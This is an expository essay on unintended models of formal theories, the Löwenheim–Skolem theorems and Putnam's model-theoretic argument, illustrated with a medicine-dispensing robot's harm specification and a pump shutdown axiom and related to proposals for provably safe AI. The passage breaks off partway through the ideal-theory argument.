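# Unintended interpretations of formal specifications and Putnam's model-theoretic argument

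## Formal languages, structures and intended readings

A formal theory is a set of sentences in an artificial language, taken as axioms. Its authors normally have a subject in mind, such as the whole numbers, points in space or the patients on a ward, and choose sentences that are true of it. But the same sentences may also be true of something else if the symbols are given meanings nobody intended. Logicians call such a reading an unintended model. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems, from the early twentieth century, show that a very large class of theories have unintended models, however carefully they are written. In the late 1970s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam used those theorems to argue that no theory, however complete, fixes what its own words refer to. Philosophers now call this the model-theoretic argument.

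Most of the literature on Putnam's model-theoretic argument concerns mathematics and realism, the view that the world is a certain way whatever anyone believes about it. The argument may also matter in practice, because some AI safety researchers want to prove theorems in which words like "harm" appear as symbols. Judging whether Putnam's worry applies to such theorems requires a little logic and an example small enough to check by hand.

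### A robot and a specification

In *Classical First-Order Logic*, Shapiro and Kouri Kissel define a formal language as a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, with rules that build longer strings from shorter ones. Parts of the language correspond to parts of English, but they remark that this correspondence "is not really a part of the formal language". The symbols ∀ ("for every"), ∃ ("there is"), → ("if … then"), ¬ ("not") and = have fixed meanings, but names and relation symbols have no meaning until somebody supplies one.

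Take a robot that dispenses medicine on a ward with two patients, a and b. The robot has two actions available, 1 and 2. Action 1 harms patient a and nobody else, action 2 harms nobody, and the ward's rules permit action 2 only. The language needs names for these four things, a one-place symbol Permitted and a two-place symbol Harms. The specification S is a single sentence:

S: ∀x ∀y (Permitted(x) → ¬Harms(x, y))

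For every x and y, if Permitted holds of x, then Harms does not hold of x and y. In plain English, this means that no permitted action harms a patient.

So far S is a string of marks, neither true nor false. It gets a truth value from a structure. Jouko Väänänen gives the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019). A structure has a domain, which is any non-empty set. It assigns one member of the domain to each name, and to each relation symbol with n places it assigns a set of n-tuples from the domain. Logicians call that set the symbol's extension. For the robot:

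- the domain is {a, b, 1, 2}, and each name stands for the object it appears to stand for;
- the extension of Permitted is {2};
- the extension of Harms is {(1, a)}.

The pairs are ordered, so (1, a) means that action 1 harms patient a, not the other way round. This assignment is the intended interpretation, the one the people who wrote S had in mind.

Truth in a structure builds up from the smallest sentences, following a definition by the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. Harms(1, a) is true because the pair (1, a) belongs to the extension of Harms, and Harms(2, a) is false because (2, a) does not. "Not" reverses a truth value. An "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. A sentence that begins "for every x" is true when the rest holds for each object in the domain. To evaluate S, then, one goes through the pairs:

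| x | y | Permitted(x) | Harms(x, y) | Permitted(x) → ¬Harms(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | false | true | true |
| 1 | b | false | false | true |
| 2 | a | true | false | true |
| 2 | b | true | false | true |

Every line is true. The variables also range over pairs such as (a, 1) and (2, 2), and the conditional is true for these too, because 2 is the only member of Permitted's extension and no pair in the extension of Harms begins with 2. S is therefore true in this structure. If the ward permitted both actions, the extension of Permitted would be {1, 2}, so the first line and S would both be false.

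Wilfrid Hodges writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* that to call a sentence true in a structure is just to claim that the sentence is true under the interpretation the structure gives it.

### Three things called "model"

Logicians call a structure a model of a theory when every sentence of the theory is true in it. Scientists and engineers use the word almost the other way round: their model is a description of some system, so it sits on the side of the theory and not of the things the theory is about. Hodges passes on a report that the Australian Navy once hired a model theorist to work on "modelling hydrodynamic phenomena". In AI, people also call the trained program itself a model. The debate over safety specifications involves all three, and they need separate names:

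- Structure: a domain together with an assignment of objects, sets and relations to the symbols of a language.
- Unintended model: a structure in which every sentence of a theory is true although its symbols do not mean what the authors meant. Only this phrase keeps the logician's word.
- World model: a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- AI system: the trained program, alone or with the hardware it runs.

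A world model of the ward would be something like a procedure that calculates the effect on each patient from the drug and dose. The structure above contains only the results, as a table of who harms whom.

### Proof and consistency

A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and the rules depend only on the shapes of the sentences. Suppose the theory consists of S and Permitted(2). Substituting 2 for x and a for y in S gives Permitted(2) → ¬Harms(2, a). Together with Permitted(2), this yields ¬Harms(2, a), which we read as "action 2 does not harm patient a". Every step would remain valid if "Harms" were replaced with "Blorp" throughout.

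Two results connect proof with truth. Soundness means that if the premises are true in a structure, any conclusion proved from them is also true in it. Completeness, the converse, means that any sentence true in every structure where the premises are true can be proved from them. Kurt Gödel established completeness for first-order logic around 1930.

A theory is consistent if nobody can derive a contradiction from it. Adding Permitted(1) and Harms(1, a) to S makes it inconsistent, since S and Permitted(1) yield ¬Harms(1, a). It follows from completeness that every consistent set of first-order sentences is true in some structure. Putnam relies on this result, which Drew Khlentzos sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem*. Consistency therefore guarantees that a theory is true in some structure, but not in any particular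 one, including the one its writers intended.

A first-order sentence, such as S, has variables that range only over the objects in the domain. Second-order logic adds variables for properties of those objects and relations among them. With these we can state, for example, that a property belongs to all the numbers if 0 has it and, whenever a number has it, the next number does too.

### Structures with the same shape

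Two structures can have the same pattern even if they have no objects in common. Khlentzos, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory: Core Ideas*, uses a theory of three sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not Jamaican (Jb, Jp and ¬Jg). In the intended structure, the names stand for the three men and the extension of J is {Bolt, Powell}. Another structure has a domain that contains only the numbers 3, 4 and 5. Here b stands for 3, g for 4 and p for 5, and the extension of J is {3, 5}, the odd numbers. All three sentences are also true in this structure, where they are about numbers rather than sprinters.

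The two structures are isomorphic. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching of two domains (here Bolt with 3, Gatlin with 4, and Powell with 5) that pairs what each name stands for in one structure with what it stands for in the other. A relation must also hold among some objects exactly when it holds among their counterparts. Since the truth of longer sentences depends step by step on the truth of shorter ones, every sentence of the language has the same truth value in both structures. Adding axioms in the same vocabulary therefore cannot exclude the numbers without also excluding the sprinters.

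### What makes "Harms" mean harm

One could also ask what makes the robot's symbol "Harms" mean harm, and not some other relation that fits the same sentences. The extension {(1, a)} does not settle this, because any relation that holds only of action 1 and patient a has that extension. Nor does a structure distinguish a change in meaning from a change in the facts. The extension of "Permitted" is {1, 2} whether the ward permits both actions or the ward stays as it is but "Permitted" means "available".

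An old answer is that the axioms themselves fix the meanings. By the end of the nineteenth century geometers had mostly stopped using "point" and "line" as words for parts of space and treated them as bare symbols in axioms, and many held that the axioms implicitly define those symbols. Hodges calls the doctrine nonsense and traces it to a faulty inference from a correct observation about abelian groups, which are sets with an addition, a zero and a minus that obey four familiar laws. Zero and addition determine minus, because −a must be whatever gives zero when added to a. But two groups can share zero and minus and still differ over addition. For example, if 1 and 2 trade places throughout the addition table of the integers, and −1 and −2 do the same, then zero and minus are unchanged and all four laws still hold, but 1 + 1 = 4. The geometer Moritz Pasch had already insisted in 1882 that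 geometric axioms only relate the concepts "point" and "line" to one another and don't explain what they mean. David Hilbert nevertheless opened his *Grundlagen der Geometrie* of 1899 by claiming that his axioms describe relations such as "between" exactly. Gottlob Frege refuted the doctrine only after Hilbert had made this claim.

Pasch's view fits the robot well. S only relates two symbols, by requiring that no pair in the extension of Harms begin with a member of the extension of Permitted. There are 64 ways to choose some of the two actions for Permitted and some of the four action–patient pairs for Harms, and 25 of them make S true. Adding all the particular facts (Harms(1, a), ¬Harms(1, b), Permitted(2) and so on) cuts the 25 down to one, but only if "1" still names action 1 and "a" still names patient a. The intended reading now depends on the names, as it depended on Harms before,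 and something has to fix what they stand for.

Another answer is to define harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, do this with causal models, systems of equations that describe which variables influence which. They add a variable for the outcome, a utility for each outcome and a default utility. In the simplest cases, an action harms someone under their definition if the outcome is worse than the default and some alternative action would have led to a better one. On the ward, action 1 would leave patient a below the default, and action 2 would not. This is progress on a vague word, since a machine can evaluate the condition. But "utility", "default" and the causal equations need intended readings of their own. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) offers a rival definition, and recovers the one by Beckers and colleagues only under several extra restrictions, including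 deterministic models and utilities that do not depend on the action. So even without exotic structures, two careful formalizations of one English word pick out different relations in general.

A third possible source of the intended reading is how people use the theory. Gaifman (2004), in *Non standard models in a broader perspective*, holds that ordinary mathematical practice implies a particular structure as its subject matter, "what it is all about", and that a fully formalized theory does not capture this. If set theory is about a domain that includes uncountable sets (infinite sets too large to match one-to-one with the whole numbers), then a countable structure that satisfies its axioms must be unintended. On this view, whether a structure is intended depends on the practice, not on the sentences of the theory. This seems right as a description, but it leaves open which part of the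 practice picks out the structure, and this is the point Putnam presses.

These issues are no concern for a ward with four objects, but they matter for AI because several groups of researchers propose to prove that an AI system satisfies a formal specification, which may mention harm or honesty. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that come with a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to a world model. Its example specifications include truthfulness and never taking an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human, and it sketches a household robot that must let no harm come to people. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes guaranteed safety by design among its topics. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) looks for bounds on the probability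 that an action violates a given safety specification. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove, under stated assumptions, a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They define danger relative to a harmful event H, which the designers must choose, and "honest" means that the predictor approximates the probabilities its prior and data support, without regard to the effects of its answers. Their argument for the predictor's accuracy explicitly assumes that it covers the intended reading of the statements people put to it. They defend this assumption informally and propose tests for it, such as whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation, but they concede that competence with language does not by itself guarantee the intended denotation.

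## The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems and nonstandard models

First-order sentences can describe a domain as small as the hospital ward's up to isomorphism, meaning that every model of the description has the same structure as the ward. The sentences need only list what Permitted and Harms hold of and say that a, b, 1 and 2 are four different objects and that nothing else exists. Two theorems about the sizes of models prove that no first-order description can do this for an infinite domain. A first-order theory of the natural numbers, or of an endless series of time steps, always has models whose structure differs from the intended one.

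### The two theorems

In the 1870s Georg Cantor began to compare infinite sets by pairing off their members. Two sets have the same size, or cardinality, if there is a one-to-one correspondence between them. Halving matches the even numbers with the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …, so these sets have the same size although one is part of the other. A set is countable if it is finite or has the size of the natural numbers. Cantor proved that the real numbers are uncountable, so every attempt to match them with the natural numbers leaves some out.

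According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox*, Leopold Löwenheim proved in 1915 that a first-order sentence with a model has a countable model, and Thoralf Skolem extended the result to countable collections of sentences in 1922. The modern versions use the notion of an elementary substructure. A substructure of a model M contains some of M's objects, and every symbol stands for the same relation among them as it does in M. The substructure is elementary if every formula about those objects has the same truth value in it as in M. For example, if < is the only symbol, the integers form a substructure of the real numbers, but not an elementary one, because "something lies between 0 and 1" is true among the reals and false among the integers.

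Let M be any infinite structure for a first-order language with countably many symbols.

- Downward theorem: for every countable set A of M's objects, M has a countably infinite elementary substructure that contains A.
- Upward theorem: for every cardinality κ at least as great as M's, M has an elementary extension with exactly κ objects, that is, a structure of that size in which M is an elementary substructure.

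Together the theorems imply that a theory in a countable language with an infinite model has models of every infinite size. Since isomorphic structures have equally many objects, no such theory is categorical. The theorems do not apply to the theory of the ward, whose models all have four objects. A theory has no countable model if its language has uncountably many names and its axioms say that they all stand for different things.

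### How the proofs go

The proof of the downward theorem uses a Skolem function for every formula of the form ∃y ψ(y, x₁, …, xₙ). This function takes objects x₁, …, xₙ and returns a witness, which is some y that makes ψ true, whenever M contains one. We build the collection B by starting with A, applying all the functions to its members, adding the results, and repeating without end. A countable language has only countably many formulas, so each round adds only countably many objects and B is still countable.

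B is also elementary. Suppose M contains a y that stands in some relation to certain objects of B. There are only finitely many of these objects, so all of them were present after some round, and the next round added a suitable y. Every existential claim about B's objects that is true in M therefore has a witness in B. The other logical words cannot make a sentence's truth value differ between M and B, since "for every" means "there is no exception" and the rest only combine sentences that already have the same truth value in both.

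On the real line, for example, the process can start with 0 and use three functions, which return the midpoint of two numbers, the number one higher, and the number one lower. Applying them repeatedly yields ½, ¼, ¾, 2, −1 and eventually every fraction whose denominator is a power of two. The set of these fractions is countable, and no first-order sentence about < distinguishes it from the reals. For richer languages, nobody can normally write the functions down. Hart (2012), in *Applications of the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. Part I*, remarks that a structure has very many elementary substructures and that we have no idea how to describe them explicitly.

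Choosing all these functions at once requires the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many choices without a rule for making them. Espíndola, in *Löwenheim-Skolem theorems and Choice principles*, notes that a weaker principle, dependent choice, is enough and is equivalent to the countable version of the theorem. Skolem avoided choice in 1922 by proving a weaker result, in which the countable model need not be part of the original one.

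The upward theorem relies on compactness, the fact that a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite subset of it does. Compactness follows from the completeness theorem, by which a contradiction can be derived from any set that has no model. The derivation uses only finitely many sentences from the set, so those sentences have no model either.

To enlarge M, we start with all the sentences true in it, using a language with a name for each of its objects. We then add κ new names and, for each pair of them, a sentence stating that they name different objects. Any finite subset of these sentences mentions only finitely many new names, and M is infinite, so those names can be assigned to different objects in M. By compactness, the whole set has a model. This model has at least κ objects, and a general version of the downward theorem gives one with exactly κ.

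### Skolem's paradox

Set theory is a first-order theory, and one of its theorems is that uncountable sets exist. Yet if it has a model, it has a countable one. Skolem pointed out in 1922 that this looks like a contradiction. The problem is easiest to examine in a countable model M that uses the real membership relation and contains every member of its members. Such a countable model exists if any model with these two properties exists.

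1. M satisfies Cantor's theorem, so M contains an object r of which the formula "x is uncountable" is true.
2. M is countable and contains all the members of r, so r has only countably many members.
3. Written out, the formula is ¬∃f (f is a one-to-one correspondence between the natural numbers and x).
4. To evaluate a formula in M, one lets ∃f range over the objects in M and nothing else.
5. Correspondences between the natural numbers and r do exist, by step 2, but none of them is an object in M. The formula is therefore true of r in M, although r is countable.

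There is no contradiction, because the English sentence "r is uncountable" means that no correspondence exists anywhere, while the formula is true in M as long as no correspondence exists in M.

One might still expect the axioms to force M to contain the missing sets. The power set axiom, for example, demands for every set x a set y of all its subsets. But "all" has the same restriction here. The axiom is true in M if y contains those subsets of x that belong to M, and for an infinite x most subsets do not. In the same way, the object that satisfies "x is the set of real numbers" in M contains only countably many reals. Extra first-order axioms do not help, because the downward theorem applies to the extended theory too. (Second-order set theory has no such countable models, as Ernst Zermelo proved in 1930.)

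A countable model of set theory need not interpret "∈" as the real membership relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions countable models that contain the set of all real numbers as a single object. This is possible because the relation they assign to "∈" links only countably many objects to that set.

Sher, in *The Logical Roots of Indeterminacy*, quotes Skolem as concluding in 1929 that nothing absolutely uncountable can enter mathematics except by "a pure dogma". Most mathematicians have been content with the resolution of the apparent contradiction. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, is also content with it as far as the mathematics goes. He calls the contradiction easy to resolve and locates the trouble in the philosophy of language. Some notions of size are not relative to a model. For example, "x has exactly seventeen members" is true of an object in a model of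 set theory only if exactly seventeen objects in that model stand in the model's membership relation to it.

### Numbers beyond all the numerals

Engineering makes little use of uncountable sets, but it does use the natural numbers, and they have unintended models too. Let T be the set of all first-order sentences true of the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and <. T is as complete as a first-order theory in that language can be. Add to T a new name c and the sentences c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite subset of the new sentences contains a largest numeral, say 1,000, so the subset and T are both true of the natural numbers if c stands for 1,001. By compactness, T and all the new sentences together have a model.

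In that model c is greater than 0, 1, 2 and every other number that a numeral names. Logicians call such an object a nonstandard number. Because the model satisfies T, c behaves like a number in every way that a first-order sentence can express. It is even or odd, and it has a prime factor and a successor. It also has a predecessor, c − 1, since every number but 0 has one. But c − 1 is also nonstandard, because if it were an ordinary number, c would be one too. Subtracting 1 from c repeatedly therefore never reaches an ordinary number, and there is no smallest nonstandard number. By the downward theorem, the model can be countable.

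First-order induction does not rule out nonstandard elements, because it is a collection of axioms, one for each property that a formula defines. All of these axioms are true in the nonstandard model. Zero is an ordinary number, and the successor of an ordinary number is ordinary, so if a formula defined "ordinary number" in the model, induction would make every element ordinary. Since some elements are not ordinary, no formula in the language defines "ordinary number" there.

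### A pump that runs through every ordinary step

Suppose engineers write a first-order theory of a pump. Time consists of discrete steps 0, 1, 2, …, with the usual axioms of arithmetic, including induction for properties that mention the pump. The symbol On holds of a step if the pump runs at that step. The theory also contains these sentences:

- On(0): the pump is on at the start.
- ∀t (¬On(t) → ¬On(t + 1)): once off, it stays off.
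- ∃t ¬On(t): it shuts off at some step.

Nothing in the theory limits how long the shutdown may take. We can therefore add the sentences On(1), On(2), On(3) and so on, one for every ordinary step. A finite subset of the enlarged theory requires the pump to run only up to some particular step. If that step is 5,000, a pump that shuts off at step 5,001 in ordinary time satisfies the subset. Every finite subset thus has a model, and by compactness so does the whole theory. In this model the pump is on at every ordinary step. It still shuts off, because ∃t ¬On(t) is true, but it does so at a nonstandard step. By induction there is a first step d at which the pump is off, and the pump is on at d − 1, which is also nonstandard.

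The engineers can repair the theory by replacing the last axiom with ∃t (t ≤ 600 ∧ ¬On(t)), which puts a numerical bound on the shutdown step. The axioms of arithmetic prove that anything not greater than 600 is one of 0, 1, …, 600, so this shutdown cannot happen at a nonstandard step. Writing t ≤ k, where the theory leaves the value of k open, would not work, because k could itself stand for a nonstandard number. Any first-order repair must imply a bound like 600. If every model of a theory has the pump off at some ordinary step, then adding On(0), On(1), On(2), … leaves no model. By compactness, some finite number of these sentences already conflicts with the theory, so the theory proves that the pump is off at or before the largest step they mention.

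The unintended model matters to people who reason from the theory, although no physical pump runs on nonstandard time. Any conclusion that is false in this model cannot be proved from the axioms, even if it is true of every pump that shuts off in ordinary time.

### Finiteness and reachability

The pump is an instance of a general limit. No first-order sentence is true in exactly the finite structures. Suppose φ were such a sentence, and add to it "there are at least two things", "there are at least three things" and so on. Each finite subset of these sentences has a finite model, so the whole set has a model, which is infinite but satisfies φ. The same reasoning applies to reachability. Suppose R(x, y) held exactly when finitely many steps lead from x to y. Then R(a, b), together with "no path of one step leads from a to b", "no path of two steps leads from a to b" and so on, would have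 a model, because a long enough path satisfies any finite subset. In that model R(a, b) would be true even though no path led from a to b.

Nonstandard models also cause problems in software verification. Lotan, Frenkel and Shoham (2024), in *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic*, describe a protocol for a tree-shaped network. A node terminates once all its children have reported that they are finished, and then reports to its own parent. The safety property is that if the root has terminated, every node has. This is true of every finite tree, by induction along the path from a node to the root. But the first-order axioms for a tree also have an infinite model in which the other nodes form a line above the root with no lowest member. No node comes directly after the root, so the root has no children to wait for and terminates in a single step while all the others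 are still running.

Here the counterexample comes from an infinite network, not infinite time, since Lotan and colleagues already count steps with ordinary numbers. To rule it out, they allow only finite networks. They then show that any violation in a network of more than two nodes would also occur in a network with one fewer node, so only the smallest networks need to be checked.

The same problem has come up in other verification work. *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) reports a real verification attempt in which the invariant, a property that every step of the program should preserve, was correct for finite models but not in general. In such cases, automatic solvers typically return "unknown" or time out. *Institution-based Encoding and Verification of Simple UML State Machines in CASL/SPASS* (2020) deals with a machine whose counter should never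 exceed 4. The first-order prover could not express "reachable", so the specification left that predicate loose and added an induction axiom for the property to be proved. This was enough for the counter, but properties that compare several states would need further axioms.

The most systematic evidence that unintended models cause proofs to fail comes from separation logic, which is used to reason about programs that build lists and trees in a computer's memory. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Elad, Murali and Shoham, 2025) studies a common proof method that replaces a predicate with its definition and back again. A list from x to y, for example, is either empty, with x equal to y, or a link from x to some u followed by a list from u to y. The intended meaning admits only chains that reach y after finitely many links. Read as a bare equivalence, the definition also allows an endless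 chain that never reaches y, since each link is followed by another "list to y". Elad and colleagues use the term "rogue models" for structures that fit such a looser reading but not the intended one. They prove that, for a basic part of the logic, whenever the method fails on a valid claim, a rogue model is the reason. They also built a tool that found countermodels for many of the more than 700 test problems they ran it on. The method is still sound, so whatever it proves also holds of ordinary lists.

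Temporal logics avoid nonstandard time by stipulation. In linear temporal logic, a standard language for specifying how systems behave over time, "eventually off" is true of a run if the pump is off at the nth state for some ordinary natural number n. The infinite set "eventually off", "on now", "on at the next step", "on at the step after that" and so on therefore has no model, although every finite subset has one. This means compactness fails, so the construction of the rogue pump doesn't work here.

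For more expressive logics, the stipulation can rule out a complete proof system. Andréka, Németi and Sain, in *A Complete Logic for Reasoning About Programs via Nonstandard Model Theory I*, examine first-order dynamic logic, whose sentences state what holds after a program has run. Its standard semantics tacitly uses the ordinary numbers, and they report that not even a very small part of the language then has a satisfactory complete proof system. They therefore make time an explicit part of the structure, along with data, storage locations and a function that gives the content of each location at each time. Time need only satisfy chosen axioms, such as those of arithmetic. This restores a complete system whose proofs a machine can check, but it also allows nonstandard runs again.

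### What stays fixed

The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems yield elementary extensions and substructures, which satisfy the same first-order sentences as the original structure. If the actual pump shuts off at step 40, then ¬On(40) is true in every elementary extension of its history, whatever nonstandard steps the extension adds. The rogue pump is possible only because the engineers' theory doesn't specify the step at which the pump shuts off.

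The theorems also do not change what a word is about. Putnam points out that the predicates of a countable submodel stand for the same relations, restricted to fewer objects. If a structure contains all the cats in the world and uncountably many points of space, the downward theorem lets us keep every cat and discard most of the points, so "cat" is still true of exactly the same animals. The upward theorem cannot add a cat, because there are finitely many cats and a first-order sentence can state their number. The same holds for "harm", since an action that harms a patient in the original structure still does so in any elementary substructure that contains them both.

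Replacing the sprinters with numbers was a different operation, and it needed a domain of only three objects. Sher distinguishes the two effects: every first-order theory with an infinite domain has non-isomorphic models, while every consistent theory, however small its domain, has isomorphic models made of different objects. Putnam's conclusion about ordinary words depends on the second effect.

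## Putnam's model-theoretic argument

Putnam presented his argument several times between 1976 and 1981, and the versions rely on different theorems. All of them attack a position he called metaphysical realism. In *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, Button draws three claims of this position from Putnam's writings: the world consists of a fixed totality of objects that exist independently of minds, truth involves some correspondence between words and those objects, and the theory that people would be most justified in believing might still be false. These claims are close to common sense. Putnam asks how a word comes to correspond to some objects and not to others, and he thinks a realist has no good answer.

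Readers often confuse three versions of the argument. The constructibility argument is about sets and uses the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems. The permutation argument reassigns what words refer to and applies to any subject. The ideal-theory argument is about the theory that scientists would accept in the long run, and its conclusion is that this theory cannot be false. The distinction matters because a permutation never changes a sentence's truth value, while the other two constructions can make a false sentence true under the new interpretation.

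### What could fix an interpretation

Putnam finds it unhelpful, and probably bad science, to suppose as some philosophers do that the mind can grasp sets or concepts directly. That leaves two kinds of constraint on how to interpret a language. Theoretical constraints are the sentences that an interpretation must make true, such as the axioms of set theory or the whole of accepted science. Operational constraints come from measurement and observation, and an interpretation meets them if it gives every measured quantity its actual value. On the hospital ward, S is a theoretical constraint, and a nurse's record that patient a fell ill after action 1 is an operational one.

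Putnam argues that measurement adds at most countably many facts, even on a generous assumption about how much people can measure. He supposes that there are countably many physical magnitudes, and that we know the value of each to any desired rational accuracy at every place and time with rational coordinates. There are only countably many rational numbers, so there are only countably many combinations of magnitude, place, time and accuracy. A single real number can encode all the results in its digits.

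One might object that the argument covers only the measurements people make, not those they could have made. A detector that reports each minute whether a particle is present in a small region around its centre produces countably many reports, even if it runs forever. But if someone had nudged it r centimetres to the left, it would have reported on a different region, and there are uncountably many distances r. Putnam replies that nobody could know r exactly. At best, we could know facts such as "if someone did A, to within this tolerance, a result in that range would follow with a probability between p and q". If the tolerances and probabilities are fractions, there are countably many such facts. He adds that the word "would" also needs an interpretation, so we cannot use facts about what would have happened to fix the interpretation of everything else.

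### Sets, coins and the axiom of constructibility

By the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, some countable model preserves all these measured values and makes every accepted sentence true, although "uncountable" has an unintended meaning in that model, as in Skolem's paradox. A mathematician may not mind, because if the same sentences are true in the countable model and the intended one, mathematics is the same in both. Putnam therefore looked for a sentence whose truth value differs between models that meet all the constraints, and chose "V = L".

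Gödel introduced this axiom in 1938. Imagine building sets in stages, where each stage adds only the sets that a formula can define from what earlier stages contain, and where the stages continue far beyond the finite ones. L is the collection of everything that appears at some stage, and V is the collection of all sets, so "V = L" means that every set is constructible in this way. The usual axioms of set theory, known as ZF, neither prove nor refute it. Gödel came to think it false, and many set theorists share his view. Putnam's argument is that, on a realist view, there may be nothing here to be right or wrong about:

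1. Only theoretical and operational constraints could fix the intended interpretation of set theory.
2. The operational constraints amount to countably many facts, which one real number can encode.
3. For every real number there is a model of ZF and V = L that contains it and whose natural numbers are the ordinary ones.
4. So some model makes all of accepted science true, gives every measured quantity its actual value and makes "V = L" true, even if some sets are not constructible.
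5. Unless our axioms already settle the matter, this model meets every constraint, and so does some model in which "V = L" is false.
6. Therefore "V = L" has no determinate truth value.

Button illustrates the surprising third premise with an idealized coin tossed infinitely many times. Let s be the set of numbers n for which the nth toss lands heads. Since the tosses are random, we have no reason to expect any definition to yield s, and a realist might take the coin as evidence that some sets are not constructible. Yet by Putnam's theorem, there is a model that contains s and satisfies "s is constructible". This model resembles the one in which the pump shuts off at a nonstandard step. If s is not really constructible, the model can only "construct" it along a series of stages that satisfies the formula for "every part has a first stage" even though some part of the series descends without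 end.

Putnam's proof of this premise contains a mistake. A theorem by Joseph Shoenfield implies that the statement is true of all sets if it is true of the constructible ones, so Putnam only has to verify it within L. There he takes L itself as a model that contains s and uses the downward theorem to reduce it to a countable model. Bays objected to this last step in *On Putnam and His Models* (2001), as Daniel Velleman had in 1998. The downward theorem covers only structures whose domains are sets, and L is too large to be a set. If the theorem covered larger collections, set theory could prove that it has a model and is therefore consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that set theory can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

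The proof works if we assume there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZF cannot prove it exists. The sets constructed before that stage do form a set, so the downward theorem applies to it. But according to Bays, this leaves Putnam with a dilemma. A realist who accepts only ZF can reject the assumption and therefore the proof, while one who accepts the assumption has a stronger theory than ZF, and Putnam has produced an odd model only of ZF. Bays thinks Putnam cannot escape this dilemma, because Putnam's theorem implies that ZF has a model, which ZF cannot prove if ZF is consistent.

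Button agrees that the constructibility argument has serious problems. A realist can escape it, he notes, by adopting an axiom that implies V ≠ L, since no model of V = L satisfies that axiom. (Putnam had answered that realists cannot settle such a question by stipulation.) But Button defends the simpler argument from countable models. If a realist's theory T₀ includes a modest amount of mathematics, it proves that if T₀ is consistent, it has a countable model. She believes that T₀ is true, so she must believe that it is consistent and therefore that it has a countable model. She may add "T₀ is consistent" to her theory and say that only models of the expanded theory matter, but T₀ proves the same conditional for that theory, and for the one after that. The permutation argument is just as secure, because its theorem is provable in very weak set theories. So Bays's objection undermines the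 claim that "V = L" lacks a truth value, but not the mathematics behind Putnam's doubts about reference.

### Cats and cherries

The permutation argument has nothing to do with infinity:

1. The constraints on an interpretation determine only which sentences it has to make true.
2. Any rearrangement of the objects in a domain turns one interpretation into another that gives every sentence the same truth value.
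3. If the rearrangement moves the object that a name stands for, the name stands for something else under the new interpretation. The same applies to a predicate if the rearrangement changes its extension.
4. So if one of the two interpretations meets the constraints, the other does too.
5. Nothing besides the constraints could fix what words refer to.
6. Therefore there is no fact about which of the two interpretations is the intended one.

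The second premise follows from the fact that isomorphic structures make the same sentences true. A permutation π is a one-to-one matching of a domain with itself. We can use it to reinterpret the language so that a name that stood for x now stands for π(x), and a relation symbol that held of the pair (x, y) now holds of (π(x), π(y)). The old and new interpretations are isomorphic, like the sprinters and the numbers, except that both contain the same objects.

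In *Naturalizing semantics and Putnam's model-theoretic argument*, Bianchi (2002) describes an interpretation on which "Aristotle" refers to Kant. Every true sentence about Aristotle stays true if we adjust the other words so that Kant satisfies the predicates that Aristotle did. Bianchi also points out that the result holds for second-order languages and languages with words such as "possibly", as well as for first-order languages.

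The best-known example comes from Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), which reinterprets the sentence "A cat is on a mat". In any possible situation where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual meanings. In all remaining situations, "mat" refers to quarks. Nothing sits on a quark, so the sentence is false there, as it is under the usual reading. The sentence therefore keeps its truth value in every possible situation, but in the actual world it is now about cherries on trees. Putnam proved that a whole language can be reinterpreted in this way, so even a complete account of the conditions under which each sentence would be true does not settle what its words refer to.

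In the example of the robot on the ward, we can swap actions 1 and 2 throughout the interpretation and leave the patients where they are. The name "1" then stands for action 2, and "2" for action 1. The extension of Permitted changes from {2} to {1}, and the extension of Harms from {(1, a)} to {(2, a)}. The sentence Harms(1, a) is still true, because "1" names action 2 and the pair (2, a) belongs to the new extension. S and every other sentence that was true before are also still true. But "Harms" now picks out a different relation, which links patient a to an action that harms nobody.

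The swap does not make the safety claim easier to satisfy. If S were false on the intended reading, it would also be false after the swap, because a permutation preserves truth values.

Willard Van Orman Quine had made much the same point with what he called proxy functions. Such a function assigns a stand-in to every object, for example the whole universe minus that object. If "rabbit" applies to the stand-ins of rabbits, and all other predicates shift in the same way, no sentence changes its truth value. Bianchi notes that Putnam saw himself as extending Quine's results. Haukioja (2017), in *Postscript*, lists Putnam's argument, Quine's, and Saul Kripke's sceptical puzzle about following rules as the three central arguments about indeterminate reference in analytic philosophy. He adds that the topic has not been fashionable for some time.

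Sher observes in *The model-theoretic argument* that identity, "there is" and number words such as "exactly two" keep their reference under every permutation. The same is true of the symbols ∀, → and ¬ in S, so only the reference of Permitted, Harms, and the names of the actions and patients is uncertain.

### A theory that cannot be false

The ideal-theory argument starts from a theory and looks for a reading of it that is true of the world. In *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out its logical steps, which come to this:

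1. Let T be an ideal theory. It is consistent, it has every virtue that scientists value, and all its predictions about what people can observe are correct.
2. The world contains infinitely many things, and T implies that it does.
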